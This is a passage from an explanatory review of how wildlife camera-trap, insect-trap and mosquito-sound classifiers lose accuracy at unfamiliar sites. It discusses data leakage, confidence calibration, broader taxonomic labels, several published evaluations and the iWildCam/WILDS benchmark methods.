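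Background swaps and attention maps also need no labelled animals from the new site, so a team can use them on a classifier that scores 96% at its old cameras before relying on it anywhere else.

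## Insects in traps and mosquitoes on recordings

At the desert cameras, detectors lost much less accuracy at new sites than classifiers did, but insect detectors can lose far more than those detectors did. Alsini describes one that scored 96.1% mean average precision on test pictures from its source data set and 25.8% on pictures from 27 grassland plots. The plots appear to come from a 2026 study by Künast, Jeschke, Mäder and Meyer, who used camera traps to measure how mowing affects insects and other arthropods. The team had built the detector by fine-tuning (further training) an existing network on published pictures from a do-it-yourself trap.

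For every 1,000 insects in the source test pictures, the detector found 930 and drew about 36 wrong boxes. For every 1,000 in the grassland pictures, it found 291 and drew about 410 wrong boxes. More than half of the roughly 700 grassland boxes were therefore wrong, but someone who only counted boxes would see a moderate undercount.

### Three explanations for one drop

The review gives three causes for the 70-point difference. The grassland had a different community of insects, plants grew into the cameras' view, and the researchers removed near-duplicate frames that would otherwise have appeared in both training and test data. The first two made the grassland pictures harder to classify. The third made the test stricter, so part of the difference may come from a source score that was too high.

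The review does not estimate how much each cause contributed to the 70-point drop, but researchers could do so with pictures they already have. Rescoring the source test set without near-copies would show how much those copies had raised the 96.1%. Comparing recall only for insect groups that occur in both places would reduce the effect of differences between the insect communities. Comparing clear and overgrown views from the same plot in the same week would show the effect of the plants.

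Other insect systems offer some evidence on the first two causes. *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring* (2024) describes very small networks that run on a low-power chip in the trap and detect whether an insect is in view. Each network's score is the probability that it ranks a random picture with an insect above a random picture without one, so guessing scores 0.5. According to Alsini, the networks scored 0.918 to 0.964 on test pictures from their own data, 0.818 to 0.872 on an unfamiliar field data set, and only 0.588 to 0.691 on another with cluttered backgrounds. The two field data sets probably differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the idea that vegetation alone can lower scores a lot.

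The mix of insects also affects how well a classifier names them. The classifier that Sittinger and colleagues built for their flower-platform trap was 97.2% accurate on a curated test set. But on 97,671 pictures from the field, it scored between 0.20 and 0.49 for classes that group insects of varied appearance. A class such as "other flies" can contain quite different insects at each site.

Insect detectors also tend to have narrow training data. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), which presents a large collection of moth pictures, calls the lack of labelled data the biggest obstacle to training such detectors. Its own detector started from nearly 4,000 insects cut out of 300 pictures from five trap deployments.

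### How near-copies raise a score

Leakage happens easily with insect traps, because an insect may sit in front of a camera for minutes, and the trap that Sittinger and colleagues built saves a picture of each tracked insect every second.

In an invented example, a trap photographs 100 insects ten times each. The detector finds the insect in 95% of test pictures that have a near-copy in the training data, and in 60% of those that don't. The researchers shuffle the 1,000 pictures and use 80% for training. A test picture has no near-copy in training only if the other nine pictures of that insect are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so the detector scores 95%. If the researchers instead put all ten pictures of each insect together in either the training set or the test set, it scores 60%, which is a much better guide to how it will do on new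 insects.

If *c* is the share of test pictures with a near-copy in training, the score is

score = *c* × 95% + (1 − *c*) × 60%

With only two pictures of each insect, *c* is 80% and the score is 88%, so even pairs would hide most of the difference.

Many pictures can therefore come from relatively few animals. Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, assembled about a million pictures from 1,801 videos, each showing one insect, or about 550 pictures per insect on average. When an insect stayed still, they kept only one picture in every 5 to 100, depending on its class. This thinning reduces repetition but doesn't prevent leakage between training and test data, which requires keeping all the pictures from each video on the same side of the split.

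A stricter design separates places and dates as well. *Object Detection of Small Insects in Time-Lapse Camera Recordings* used test pictures from seven sites and weeks that had supplied no training or validation pictures. The researchers also found that their first set of labels was incomplete. They had run a detector on about 100,000 pictures, checked its results by hand and searched for insects it had missed, finding 5,737 insects in total. Two more detectors later found another 619. The first round had therefore missed almost 10% of the insects eventually found, so any recall calculated from it would have been too high.

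### From web photographs to light traps

Online collections can help with the shortage of trap pictures because they cover far more species. But people photographing moths can move to get a clear view, which a fixed camera can't do. *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring* (2024) measured the effect with moths from Quebec and Vermont. A classifier trained on web photographs named the species correctly in 86.14% of new web photographs and 77.81% of a small set from traps. A second classifier, which had the easier task of telling moths from other insects, dropped from 96.24% to 95.10%.

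Grele and Richards (2026), in *BugNet*, tested this pattern at four levels of classification. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders such as Lepidoptera (moths and butterflies). Grele and Richards trained a classifier on 1.12 million photographs of night-flying tropical insects from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an online archive of species records. Nearly all the photographs had order and family labels, 79% had a genus label, and only 2.6% had a species label. The classifier gives a separate answer at each level and can leave a level blank when its confidence is below 50%.

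They then ran it, without further training, on 5,000 pictures from light traps at one research station in Costa Rica and two in Ecuador. The software detected 13,739 insects, and an entomologist identified each one as far as the picture allowed. In the table, labels for insects that the entomologist could not identify at a given taxonomic level count as wrong under "all labels" and are left out of "confirmed insects".

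| Level | Balanced accuracy, web | Balanced accuracy, traps | Recall, traps | Precision, all labels | Precision, confirmed insects | Share of trap insects given a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| Family | 94.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Genus | 85.7% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 67.0% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Species | 84.3% | 79.2% | 58.5% | 29.2% | 84.4% | 0.95% |

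Balanced accuracy here differs from the average recall used so far. For each name, Grele and Richards average the recall with the share of other insects that the classifier correctly did not give that name. This share is nearly always close to 100%, because the classifier gives any one name to few insects. The score therefore falls about halfway between recall and 100%. A classifier that never got a species right would still score about 50%, and a species recall of 58.5% becomes a balanced accuracy of 79.2%.

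At the family and genus levels, the classifier scored higher on trap pictures than on web photographs. The trap scores cover only insects that the entomologist could identify, which tend to be the large, clear ones, so the higher scores don't mean that traps take better pictures. About a fifth of the insects in the traps were too small (under two to four millimetres) for anyone to identify consistently below the level of order. Genus precision approached 100% only for insects more than about three centimetres across.

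### Why species precision was both 29% and 84%

The percentages imply that the classifier gave a species name to about 130 of the 13,739 insects. The entomologist had confirmed the species of about 45 of these, and the classifier was right on 38 of them, or 84.4%. The entomologist couldn't identify the other 85 or so to species. Counting all of those as errors lowers the accuracy to 38 out of 130, or 29.2%.

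Neither figure is the true precision. Some of the 85 unconfirmed labels may be right. But the classifier covered only 34 species, and a tropical forest has many times that number of night-flying insect species, so many of the 85 insects probably belonged to species missing from its list. The 84.4% leaves out the insects that such a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

The species result also depends heavily on one moth species. Only two of the 34 species turned up among the identified insects, and their precision figures (75% and 85.4%) fit 3 correct labels out of 4 for one and 35 out of 41 for the other. These figures provide little evidence about the other 32 species.

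Broader labels are more reliable. At the rates in the table, the classifier would give 960 of 1,000 trapped insects an order, 589 a family, 238 a genus and about 10 a species. The entomologist would confirm about 932 of the orders, 483 of the families, 160 of the genera and 3 of the species. Even when the classifier chooses the wrong family, the order is often right. In the web photographs, it gave only 63% of mayflies the correct family, but 84% of those it got wrong still received the correct order.

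A moth count that doesn't identify species can show that fewer moths are coming to the light, but not that one species has disappeared while another has taken its place. Projects that need to identify species can at least shorten the list the classifier chooses from. Grele and Richards warn that a light-trap classifier trained on every insect in a region will include daytime and underground species that would never come to a lamp. Each adds a possible wrong answer, and a trap may attract tens of thousands of insects in a night. Checking the results is also fairly quick. One researcher validated all 13,700 or so insects in about six hours.

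### Mosquitoes under new recording conditions

Mosquito classifiers can fail even on a broad label such as genus. Each species has a characteristic wingbeat tone, so microphones could help health agencies find where disease-carrying species live. The genus *Anopheles* includes the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, while *Aedes* mosquitoes carry dengue and Zika. Agencies often choose their response by genus, because the three main genera bite at different times, breed in different places and are vulnerable to different insecticides.

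*Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 271,380 clips of nine species from five recording conditions. Each condition is a combination of place, device and surroundings, so a new condition may be a new site or just a different microphone or cage. One condition supplied 97.9% of the clips. For each species, the test withholds one condition in which it was recorded. An earlier network, published with the recordings, had a balanced accuracy (again the average recall) of 0.881 under familiar conditions and 0.175 under withheld ones. Guessing would score 0.111.

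Gong and colleagues raised the second figure to 0.305, averaged over several training runs. They analysed in detail the errors of one run, which scored 0.302. The classifier recognised almost none of the *Anopheles gambiae*, a major malaria carrier (recall 0.015), and none of the 40 clips of *Anopheles dirus*. Guessing would have done much better on both species. One possible reason is that the withheld condition differs from species to species. The classifier may have been trained on other species recorded in the condition withheld for one of these, and learned to identify those other species by the background sound.

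Scored by genus, the same run had a balanced accuracy of 0.504, against 0.333 for guessing. Much of this improvement comes from having fewer answers to choose from. One way to adjust for that is to measure how far each score moves from chance towards perfection:

(score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This gives 0.21 for species and 0.26 for genus. Scores were much higher in the condition that supplied most of the training clips, at 0.798 for species and 0.907 for genus, so predicting only the genus did not remove the drop either.

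The genus errors also matter for disease control. The classifier put 1,345 of 2,851 *Anopheles* clips (47%) in another genus. It labelled about half of the *Anopheles gambiae* clips as *Aedes aegypti*, so an agency relying on it could prepare for dengue in a place with malaria mosquitoes. Collecting more clips would not correct an error this regular.

### What each remedy did

The main improvement came from Perch 2.0, a network other researchers had trained on a large collection of animal sounds. Gong and colleagues left its internal values unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a small classifier on its output. They then tried several common additions. The table gives balanced accuracy under withheld conditions.

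| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Perch 2.0 and a simple classifier, in place of the published network | 0.175 | 0.241 |
| A penalty for differences between recording conditions | 0.232 | 0.296 |
| Four further training terms on top of that penalty | 0.296 | 0.305 (within the variation between runs) |
| Random noise added to the training data | 0.283 | 0.305 |
| Further training of the large network itself | 0.241 | 0.215 |
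| A second, weaker type of input | | Lower by 0.015 on average, in all five runs |
| Drawing on rare conditions more often in training | | Lower by 0.071 |
| Averaging the answers of five training runs | 0.305 | 0.304 |

The penalty pushes the small classifier to compute features that are similar across recording conditions. It was the only one of the five extra training terms that clearly mattered.

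One condition supplies nearly all the data. Drawing more often on the rare conditions during training improved the weakest of four sound networks by 0.034 but hurt the two strongest. Each rare condition has between 200 and 4,065 clips, so the training process repeats the same few recordings many times, which may hurt a strong network more. Gong and colleagues report the reversal but don't claim to know its cause. All of these results come from one collection, and another might give a different ranking.

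Another team's more elaborate system, which also checks whether three kinds of sound feature agree, reached 0.362. This is the best result Gong and colleagues cite for these recordings, but it is less than half the score of 0.881 under familiar conditions.

The harm from retraining the large network raises the question of whether models with fewer adjustable parts transfer better. In *Computer vision-based estimation of small arthropod biomass*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2026) made a relevant comparison between models that estimate the dry weight of arthropods from pictures taken as each animal sank through ethanol. Some of the models are neural networks that use the whole picture. Others are linear models that use measurements such as the animal's area and sinking speed. The linear models can't learn how a particular device's pictures look, because they receive only the measurements.

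The researchers had 980 animals from Danish farmland. A different team had imaged another 136 from Finnish lakes on another copy of the device, so the Finnish animals could serve as a test under new conditions. But the teams' methods differed in ways that could affect even simple measurements. The Danish team used 75% ethanol in the device and the Finnish team used 91%, which slightly changes how fast an animal sinks. The Danish team dried its animals for 72 hours at 50°C, and the Finnish team for about a day at 105°C. If the hotter oven removed more water, the measured weights would differ slightly too, and a model could appear to fail because the weights it had to match had changed.

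### Confident answers about unfamiliar animals

As the mislabelled bobcats in the desert study suggested, setting aside low-confidence answers does not catch every error. One reason is the way software usually calculates confidence. The network gives each name on its list a raw score *z*, and the software turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

confidence in name *i* = e^(*z_i*) ÷ Σ e^(*z_j*)

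Suppose a classifier gives a moth raw scores of 9, 7 and 6 for three species. Its confidence in the first is 84%. A moth of a species missing from the list might get 1, −1 and −2. The evidence for every listed species is much weaker, but the confidence in the first is again 84%, because the formula for confidence depends only on the differences between scores. The formula divides all the confidence among the listed species, with no share for "none of these".

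A familiar species in unfamiliar conditions can cause the same problem. The mosquito classifier was trained on *Anopheles dirus* but never identified it correctly. Its average confidence on clips of that species was 0.733, almost the same as its average of 0.738 on all the clips it got right.

Gong and colleagues tested letting the classifier answer only when it was confident enough. Keeping the most confident 5% of clips raised ordinary accuracy from 0.229 to 0.600. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.302 to a peak of 0.333 when 40% of clips were kept, then fell to 0.267 at 5%. The filter mostly kept clips of common, easy species. When it kept 10% of all clips, it kept 53% of those from the best-recognised species and 3% of those from *Anopheles gambiae*. A health agency looking only at ordinary accuracy would think the filter was working well, even though it discarded most of the clips of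 malaria mosquitoes.

### Broader names and the option to decline

When a classifier is unsure of the species, naming a broader group can be more useful than discarding the answer. Suppose it gives 45% confidence to one wasp species, 40% to another in the same genus and 15% to a fly. Neither wasp species would pass a 60% threshold, but their genus would, with 85%. Mahfoud and colleagues built a classifier with five levels that starts at the most specific level and moves up until its confidence reaches 60%. It was correct on 80% to 99% of test pictures, depending on the level.

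This works for a new species if it looks like its relatives and the list includes their genus or family. It doesn't help if the new species resembles something unrelated, or if a change in recording conditions makes the classifier confuse whole genera with each other, as with the mosquitoes.

Grele and Richards instead taught the classifier when to leave a taxonomic level blank. They treated a missing label in the training data as information, so the classifier learned which insects usually go without a species name. In the field, it gave a species name to only 0.67% of the insects that the entomologist could not identify to species. This avoided most overconfident names, but the classifier also missed about 40% of the insects whose species it could have named.

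A user can ask a general-purpose AI model to answer "Unknown" instead of naming a species. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models this instruction and showed them insects of 100 known species and 100 rare or possibly undescribed ones. The models are now well out of date, but the test exposed a scoring problem that remains relevant. Three models shared the best score for declining to name the unfamiliar species, 87.8%. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, also declined to name the species in every picture of a known insect, and the other two named a species for only 1% and 5% of those pictures. A model could therefore get the top score by always answering "Unknown".

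GPT-4.1 made the opposite trade, naming a species for 61% of the pictures of known insects but declining on only 55% of the unfamiliar ones. The 61% counts any species name, correct or not, and the model's F1 was zero for species and 100% for order. A project choosing a classifier that can decline needs to know how often the classifier names familiar species correctly and how often it declines on unfamiliar ones. The project can measure the second rate by leaving some species out of training and adding them to the test.

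## Classifiers trained on many sites, and a review of 201 studies

Training on more sites should make a classifier rely less on scenery. A deer photographed at hundreds of sites appears against hundreds of backgrounds, so no single background predicts it well. In Borneo, training on pictures from more habitats raised scores at new cameras, even when the total number of training pictures stayed the same. Other teams have pooled millions of pictures from many projects, and their results on new data range from 36% to above 95%.

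### Eighteen studies and four outside collections

Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, combined 6.3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies in ten US states. Because 51% of the pictures showed cattle, the team kept at most 100,000 pictures of a species from any one location, which left 2.98 million. They trained a network on a random 90% of these to recognise 58 species or groups, plus empty pictures, and it classified 96.8% of the rest correctly.

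They then tested the network on four North American collections that had supplied no training pictures. In the last column of the table, a picture counts as correct if the right name was among the network's five best guesses.

| Collection | Pictures | Accuracy | Right name in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
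| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

Nobody could have predicted these four results from the 96.8%. The Saskatchewan pictures came from the study's collaborators, and the other three sets came from public archives. The Missouri pictures first appeared in a paper about finding animals in highly cluttered scenes, which may help explain why they were the hardest.

The 2018 desert study used pictures from the same Caltech collection. Its network, trained on 13,553 pictures from ten desert cameras, was 59% accurate at nine new cameras. Tabak and colleagues used about 200 times as many training pictures, from much more varied places, and did no better in the desert. The comparison is rough because the test pictures and species lists differed, but it suggests that training on a few nearby sites can work as well as training on a great many distant ones.

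Variety in the training data still helped. Accuracy on the outside collections rose as the team increased the number of training data sets from one to three, then six, and so on up to all 18. Each added data set presumably also brought more pictures, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of variety as well as the Borneo experiment did.

A second network only had to tell empty pictures from pictures with an animal, and its score fell far less. It scored 97.3% on the American test pictures, 94.1% in Tanzania, 93.9% in New Zealand and 90.6% in South Africa, although most of the animals there were new to it.

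### Thirty-six locations in Alberta

In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) worked at a scale that a single park agency could manage, using 47,279 pictures from Parks Canada, taken at 36 locations in Alberta. The labels covered 55 classes of animal or human activity. They trained six networks on a random 90% of the pictures and tested them on the rest. They then retrained the networks on 80% of the locations and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that every location was tested. The best network scored 95.6% on the random split and 68.7% at unseen locations.

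Unfamiliar scenery probably doesn't account for all of this 27-point loss. The cameras took bursts of five frames and the random split ignored the bursts, so nearly every test frame had a near-copy in the training data, which probably made the 95.6% too high. Some species occurred at only a few locations, so the split by location could put animals in the test that were missing from the training pictures. A park that adds cameras can't avoid that problem either, so the 68.7% is still the more useful forecast for it.

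Schneider and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb for how many training pictures a species needs. Those with at least 1,000 had an average recall of 97%, compared with 75% for those with fewer than 500. But these figures come from the random split, so they are not a reliable guide for projects planning for new locations.

### MegaDetector in new regions

MegaDetector, which was trained on pictures from many projects and only has to find animals, has transferred much better than these classifiers. In the Idaho project described earlier, Beery and colleagues compared its detections with biologists' labels in six regions and found an average precision between 0.885 and 0.988. It performed very well on snowy pictures, although none of its camera-trap training pictures had snow. Its main fault was mistaking branches and rocks for animals. The team reduced these errors by discarding any box that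 stayed in the same position for many frames.

Alsini lists several later tests by other teams. One used 352,426 pictures from three regions of Bavaria. MegaDetector's accuracy was 96.0% for animals and 93.8% for people, and its daily totals closely followed those from manual review. But in one region, accuracy for people ranged from 52% to 97.9% depending on the site.

Another test compared narrow and broad training at the same new sites. One team's combined detector and classifier, trained at a single location in temperate forest, was 96% accurate there. In semi-arid heathland, with the same design of camera, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than chance. MegaDetector had 99% precision and 98% recall at the heathland sites. Its task was easier because it didn't have to sort animals into kinds, but it had also been trained on images from far more places.

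### A European classifier at unseen sites

Some classifiers that name species have also done well at new sites. DeepFaune began as a collaboration of more than 50 partners, most of them French parks, hunting federations and research groups. In *The DeepFaune initiative*, Rigoudy, Dussert and colleagues used over two million of the partners' pictures to build a classifier for 26 species or groups. MegaDetector first cropped the pictures to the animals. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.3% on pictures from the original partners that were held back from training.

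The team ran a stricter test on 213,059 cropped images of animals from five partners who had joined later and from a national park in Portugal. The classifier was right on 93.6% of single images, and on 96.7% of bursts when the software combined the scores of all the frames.

The drop from 97.3% to 93.6% understates the decline, because the first figure gives every class similar weight and the second mostly reflects common animals. Rigoudy and colleagues also published recall for each class, which allows a fairer comparison. Averaged over the 23 classes in both tests, recall on single pictures was 96.6% for the original partners and 89.6% at the new sites, so the error rate roughly tripled. Recall hardly changed for many classes, including red deer, wolves and marmots, but it fell from 98% to 43% for squirrels and from 93% to 64% for goats. Combining the frames of each burst raised the new-site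 average to 93.4%.

The new-site recalls are slightly too high because they leave out any animal that MegaDetector missed and the 4% of pictures on which the classifier's confidence was below 50%. Even so, the loss at new sites is much smaller than Tabak and colleagues found on three of their four outside collections. Training on many sites is only one possible reason. DeepFaune also used pictures cropped to the animal and a newer network, and its test sites were mostly in the same part of the world as its training sites.

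A similar classifier for northeastern North America, *DeepFaune New England*, recognises 24 species or groups and was 97% accurate on data from outside its training set.

### When a broader label counts as an error

Scores at new sites also depend on how the test treats a correct but vague answer. Fergus ran a 2026 version of DeepFaune on 20,212 pictures from a British citizen-science project. It scored 56.5% when it had to give the exact species and 91.4% when a broader group was enough. For example, DeepFaune has one label for all squirrels, so it can't separate Britain's protected red squirrels from invasive grey ones. The 35-point difference reflects which labels the classifier has, but someone who saw only the 56.5% might wrongly blame the unfamiliar British sites.

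The same question affects a larger comparison from November 2026, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, which tests four models on public collections from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi. One model, DeepFaune-SSA, classifies 33 kinds of animal in sub-Saharan Africa, and none of these collections supplied its training pictures. Another, Google's SpeciesNet, was trained on more than 65 million pictures from around the world. The other two are the single-step models mentioned earlier.

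| Model | Pictures used to learn species | Exact species correct | Animal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 52,292, regional | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| SpeciesNet | More than 65 million, worldwide | 53.0% | 97.7% |
| YOLOv10x (single-step) | Same regional collection | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x (single-step) | Same regional collection | 54.7% | 75.5% |

DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy was between 89% and 91% in all three countries. SpeciesNet found nearly as many animals but gave a species name for only 57% of the pictures, and 93.6% of those names were right. For another 31.7% of pictures, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Counting those labels as correct would raise SpeciesNet's score to about 85%, although some were as vague as "animal". The test counts them as errors because it concerns alerts, and a ranger who asked for alerts about one species would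 not receive one for "mammal". For a general survey, a broad label may be better than a wrong species name.

DeepFaune-SSA combines broad general training with a small amount of regional training. It relies on MegaDetector, and its classifier started from DINOv3, a network that Meta had already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Its advantage therefore doesn't mean that 52,292 pictures alone are enough to train a classifier that transfers well.

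Fergus, the paper's sole author, also built DeepFaune-SSA, and his group released the two single-step models. SpeciesNet ran with its default settings. Lower confidence thresholds would have made it name more species but also make more errors. The test limited each collection to 1,000 pictures per species, so a real site with a different mix of animals could give a different overall score.

New cameras in familiar projects may be an easier test than entirely new projects. Fergus first tested DeepFaune-SSA's classifier on cropped animals from cameras not used in training, but from the same projects as the training pictures, and its macro-F1 was 0.991. The complete system had a macro-F1 of 0.902 on the three outside collections. The detector missed only 1.6% of the animals, so most of the difference probably came from errors in identifying them.

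### Time-lapse pictures, small animals and rare species

Training on more sites does little to help when an animal is too small in the picture to recognise. Time-lapse cameras take pictures at fixed intervals rather than when an animal triggers them, so they photograph many small and distant animals. Alsini cites three studies in which MegaDetector, used without further training, performed poorly on such pictures.

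In Arctic tundra, the model labelled about 95% of motion-triggered pictures correctly but only 56% to 62% of time-lapse ones. It found no animal smaller than 60 pixels or farther away than 222 metres. People reviewing the same pictures found animals as small as 4 pixels and as far away as 2,551 metres.

On two freshwater lakes, it found 55% of the birds when the team set the confidence threshold very low, but only one detection in forty was correct. At a high threshold, it found 9% of them. The team went through all the pictures by hand.

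In the Everglades, MegaDetector recognised 17% of the pictures that contained a snake, while human reviewers found 96%. About one in 170 of its snake detections was correct. It did much better on snakes longer than 66 centimetres. Further training on the study's own pictures made false alarms about ten times as common.

Rare species are difficult for a different reason. Even a low error rate on a common animal can produce more false records of a rare one than there are true records. In DeepFaune's test at new sites, the classifier found 83% of the bursts that showed ibex, but only 45% of those it labelled "ibex" were right. It found 95% of the bursts that showed wolves, and 69% of its "wolf" labels were right. Anyone using these labels to map wolves would need to check them by hand. DeepFaune's software lets users set a confidence threshold for this purpose. At the default of 80%, fewer than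 1% of bursts at the new sites received a wrong label, but people had to label about 30% of the images themselves.

### How often researchers test on new data

Alsini's review, published in October 2026, gives the best available count of how often researchers check for such losses. It covers 201 journal articles from 2020 to 2026 that used software to identify, count or track wild animals in camera-trap pictures. In 124 of these studies (62%), researchers tested their system on something beyond its training data. Alsini classified each study by its most demanding test.

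| Most demanding test | Studies |
|---|---|
| A different data set | 39 |
| Whole sites held out | 61 |
| Cameras held out within a site | 9 |
| A later period | 15 |
| Random split only | 61 |
| No measured test of generalization | 16 |

The 62% includes studies that tested only on a later period at the same sites. About half of the studies (100) tested on whole new sites or a different data set. Systems in use in the field were no more likely to have been tested beyond their training data than systems that had only processed archived pictures.

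The yearly share of studies with such a test varied between 51% and 80%, with no steady rise since 2020. With about 29 studies a year, chance alone would typically move the share by around nine percentage points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. But there is no sign of the large change that might have followed the warnings of 2018 and 2020.

Alsini reports losses on new data of between six and nearly seventy points, a range taken from six cases chosen for a chart. The smallest loss was for a global classifier that a team had adapted to 15 species in Australia's Wet Tropics. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.909 in areas held out of training. The largest was the 69-point loss, described earlier, of the African-trained version of CLIP on the desert pictures. Other systems in the review fall outside this range, including the grassland insect detector described earlier, which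 lost just over seventy points. The cases also use different measures, and a twenty-point loss in accuracy may not be comparable with a twenty-point loss in F1. Alsini therefore did not combine them in a meta-analysis or give an average loss.

The review has other limits. Alsini screened the articles alone, with help from an AI tool, then rechecked a tenth of the inclusions and a tenth of the exclusions and found no disagreements. The search covered only English-language work in one database, Scopus. The detailed results leave out conference papers, where much of the research on new methods appears. The figures for losses come only from teams that chose to measure them, and those teams may differ from the 77 that didn't.

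### Whether any general test is enough

Alsini concludes that most of the lost accuracy is easy to recover, typically with a few hundred labelled pictures from the new site. O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, are much more pessimistic about what anyone can learn from tests done elsewhere.

They argue that a test score predicts errors in the field only if the test pictures vary in the same way as those in the field. For an animal in front of a camera trap, the distance, angle, background and other species present can combine in a practically unlimited number of ways. A larger test set covers more combinations but will always miss some. They conclude that, for now, the only true test of a classifier for a particular use is to run it on data from that use. In *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, the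 University of Exeter's press release about the article, Murray adds that a failing classifier can still seem very confident, as the mosquito classifier did.

Their main wildlife example is the network built by Tabak and colleagues, whose accuracy they say fell from about 97% to as low as 36%. They don't mention that it scored 91% in Saskatchewan, which would have strengthened their case, because a loss that varies between 6 and 61 points is harder to plan for than one that is always large. They also cite a study of bird flocks in which the models that scored best on standard measures were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

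For a single site, the evidence supports them. In the Alberta study, accuracy at unseen locations had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five tests, and each test averaged over about seven locations. If the locations varied independently and counted equally, the standard deviation for single locations would be about 5.7 × √7, or 15 points. A park that expected the average of 69% from one new camera could easily get 54% or 84%. Training on broad European data doesn't remove this variation. Alsini describes a classifier for 88 kinds of European mammals and birds. Its mean average precision was 90% at a new site in Germany and 83% at one in Poland, where the pictures were poorer and the cameras lower.

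This is compatible with Alsini's conclusion, because the pictures needed for a repair are data from the site of use. A team that has labelled a few hundred of them can first measure how well the classifier works there. If it then trains the classifier further on some of them, it needs to keep the rest for a second test. But the evidence that such repairs usually work comes from published examples, and teams may be less likely to publish failures. In the snake study, further training made a serious problem worse.

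The two papers disagree more about how useful general tests are. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray consider most current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. Alsini wants every study to report a score from held-out cameras beside its same-site score. Such scores can at least help a project choose a classifier. In the African comparison, DeepFaune-SSA was clearly ahead in all three countries, so a ranger in a fourth country would have good reason to try it first, but couldn't assume it would be 90% accurate there.

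Some developers already give similar advice. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes its detector for British mammals as a starting point for new sites and cameras, and DeepFaune's *A collaborative project combining millions of images and artificial intelligence* invites users to try the software on their own pictures. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want journals to make such testing easier by requiring a link to an online tool where readers can run a model on their own labelled examples. They also want researchers to publish their test pictures and state the conditions under which a score should hold.

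A local test can also go out of date. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on transfer between sites, while many ecologists need a classifier that keeps working at the same site for years. Alsini cites a classifier whose false-alarm rate in daytime pictures rose from 4% in 2017 to 22% in 2019 at the same watering points in Texas.

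## The iWildCam benchmark: can training methods close the gap?

Gathering labelled pictures from hundreds of sites is slow, so machine-learning researchers have also looked for training methods that help a classifier trained on a project's existing sites work at new ones. Comparing these methods requires a public test on pictures from cameras not used in training, and the iWildCam contests began to provide one in 2018.

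### Contests that split by camera

*The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2019) describes the first contest, which used 143 locations in the American Southwest. The organisers randomly assigned 70 to training, 5 to validation and 68 to the final test. Entrants only had to tell pictures with an animal from empty ones. The organisers' own network was right 74.1% of the time, and the best of ten teams reached 93.4% by combining five networks that worked at different picture sizes. The winning team also tried to stop the networks from associating pictures with locations, but this did not improve the score.

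All four iWildCam contests from 2018 to 2021 tested entries on cameras that were not in the training set, as Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*. By 2021 the data covered 414 locations in 12 countries, and entrants had to count the animals of each species. Most of those counts are zero, so predicting no animals at all scored better than four of the organisers' six simple counting methods. Testing at new cameras is of little use when the scoring method favours a model that detects nothing.

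### A smaller drop in accuracy than in macro-F1

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues turned the 2020 contest data into a benchmark with both a same-site and a held-out-site test. It has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras, sorted into 182 classes, including "empty". The training pictures come from 243 of the cameras, and the held-out-site test uses pictures from 48 others. The same-site test uses pictures that the training cameras took on different days.

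With ordinary training, a standard network had a macro-F1 of 0.470 at the training cameras and 0.310 at new ones. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the pictures are empty and a few species dominate the rest, so accuracy reflects little of the loss on rare animals.

The scores also depend on which cameras the researchers hold out. At another 32 new cameras, which they used for validation, macro-F1 was higher (0.374) but accuracy was lower (62.7%). Koh and colleagues point out that sets of cameras differ in their species and their share of empty frames, and that both affect the scores. They assigned cameras at random, which should make the same-site and held-out tests about equally hard, but they didn't check this by training a network on the test cameras.

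### Four training methods in formulas

Each method starts from a loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less confidence to the correct name. Let *R_d(f)* be the average loss of classifier *f* at site *d*, and *q_d* the share of training pictures from that site. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss:

L(f) = Σ q_d R_d(f)

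Cameras with more pictures get more weight here. In WILDS, the number of pictures per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Some researchers weight every site equally instead, as the version of the formula in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) does.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss at the worst training site:

minimise max_d R_d(f)

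The hope is that a classifier with no very bad training site will have no very bad new site either.

CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty to the average loss. Before a network names an animal, it reduces the picture to a list of numbers called features. For each site, let *μ_d* be the average of these features and *C_d* their covariance, which describes how they vary together. Apart from scaling constants, training minimises

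L(f) + λ Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²)

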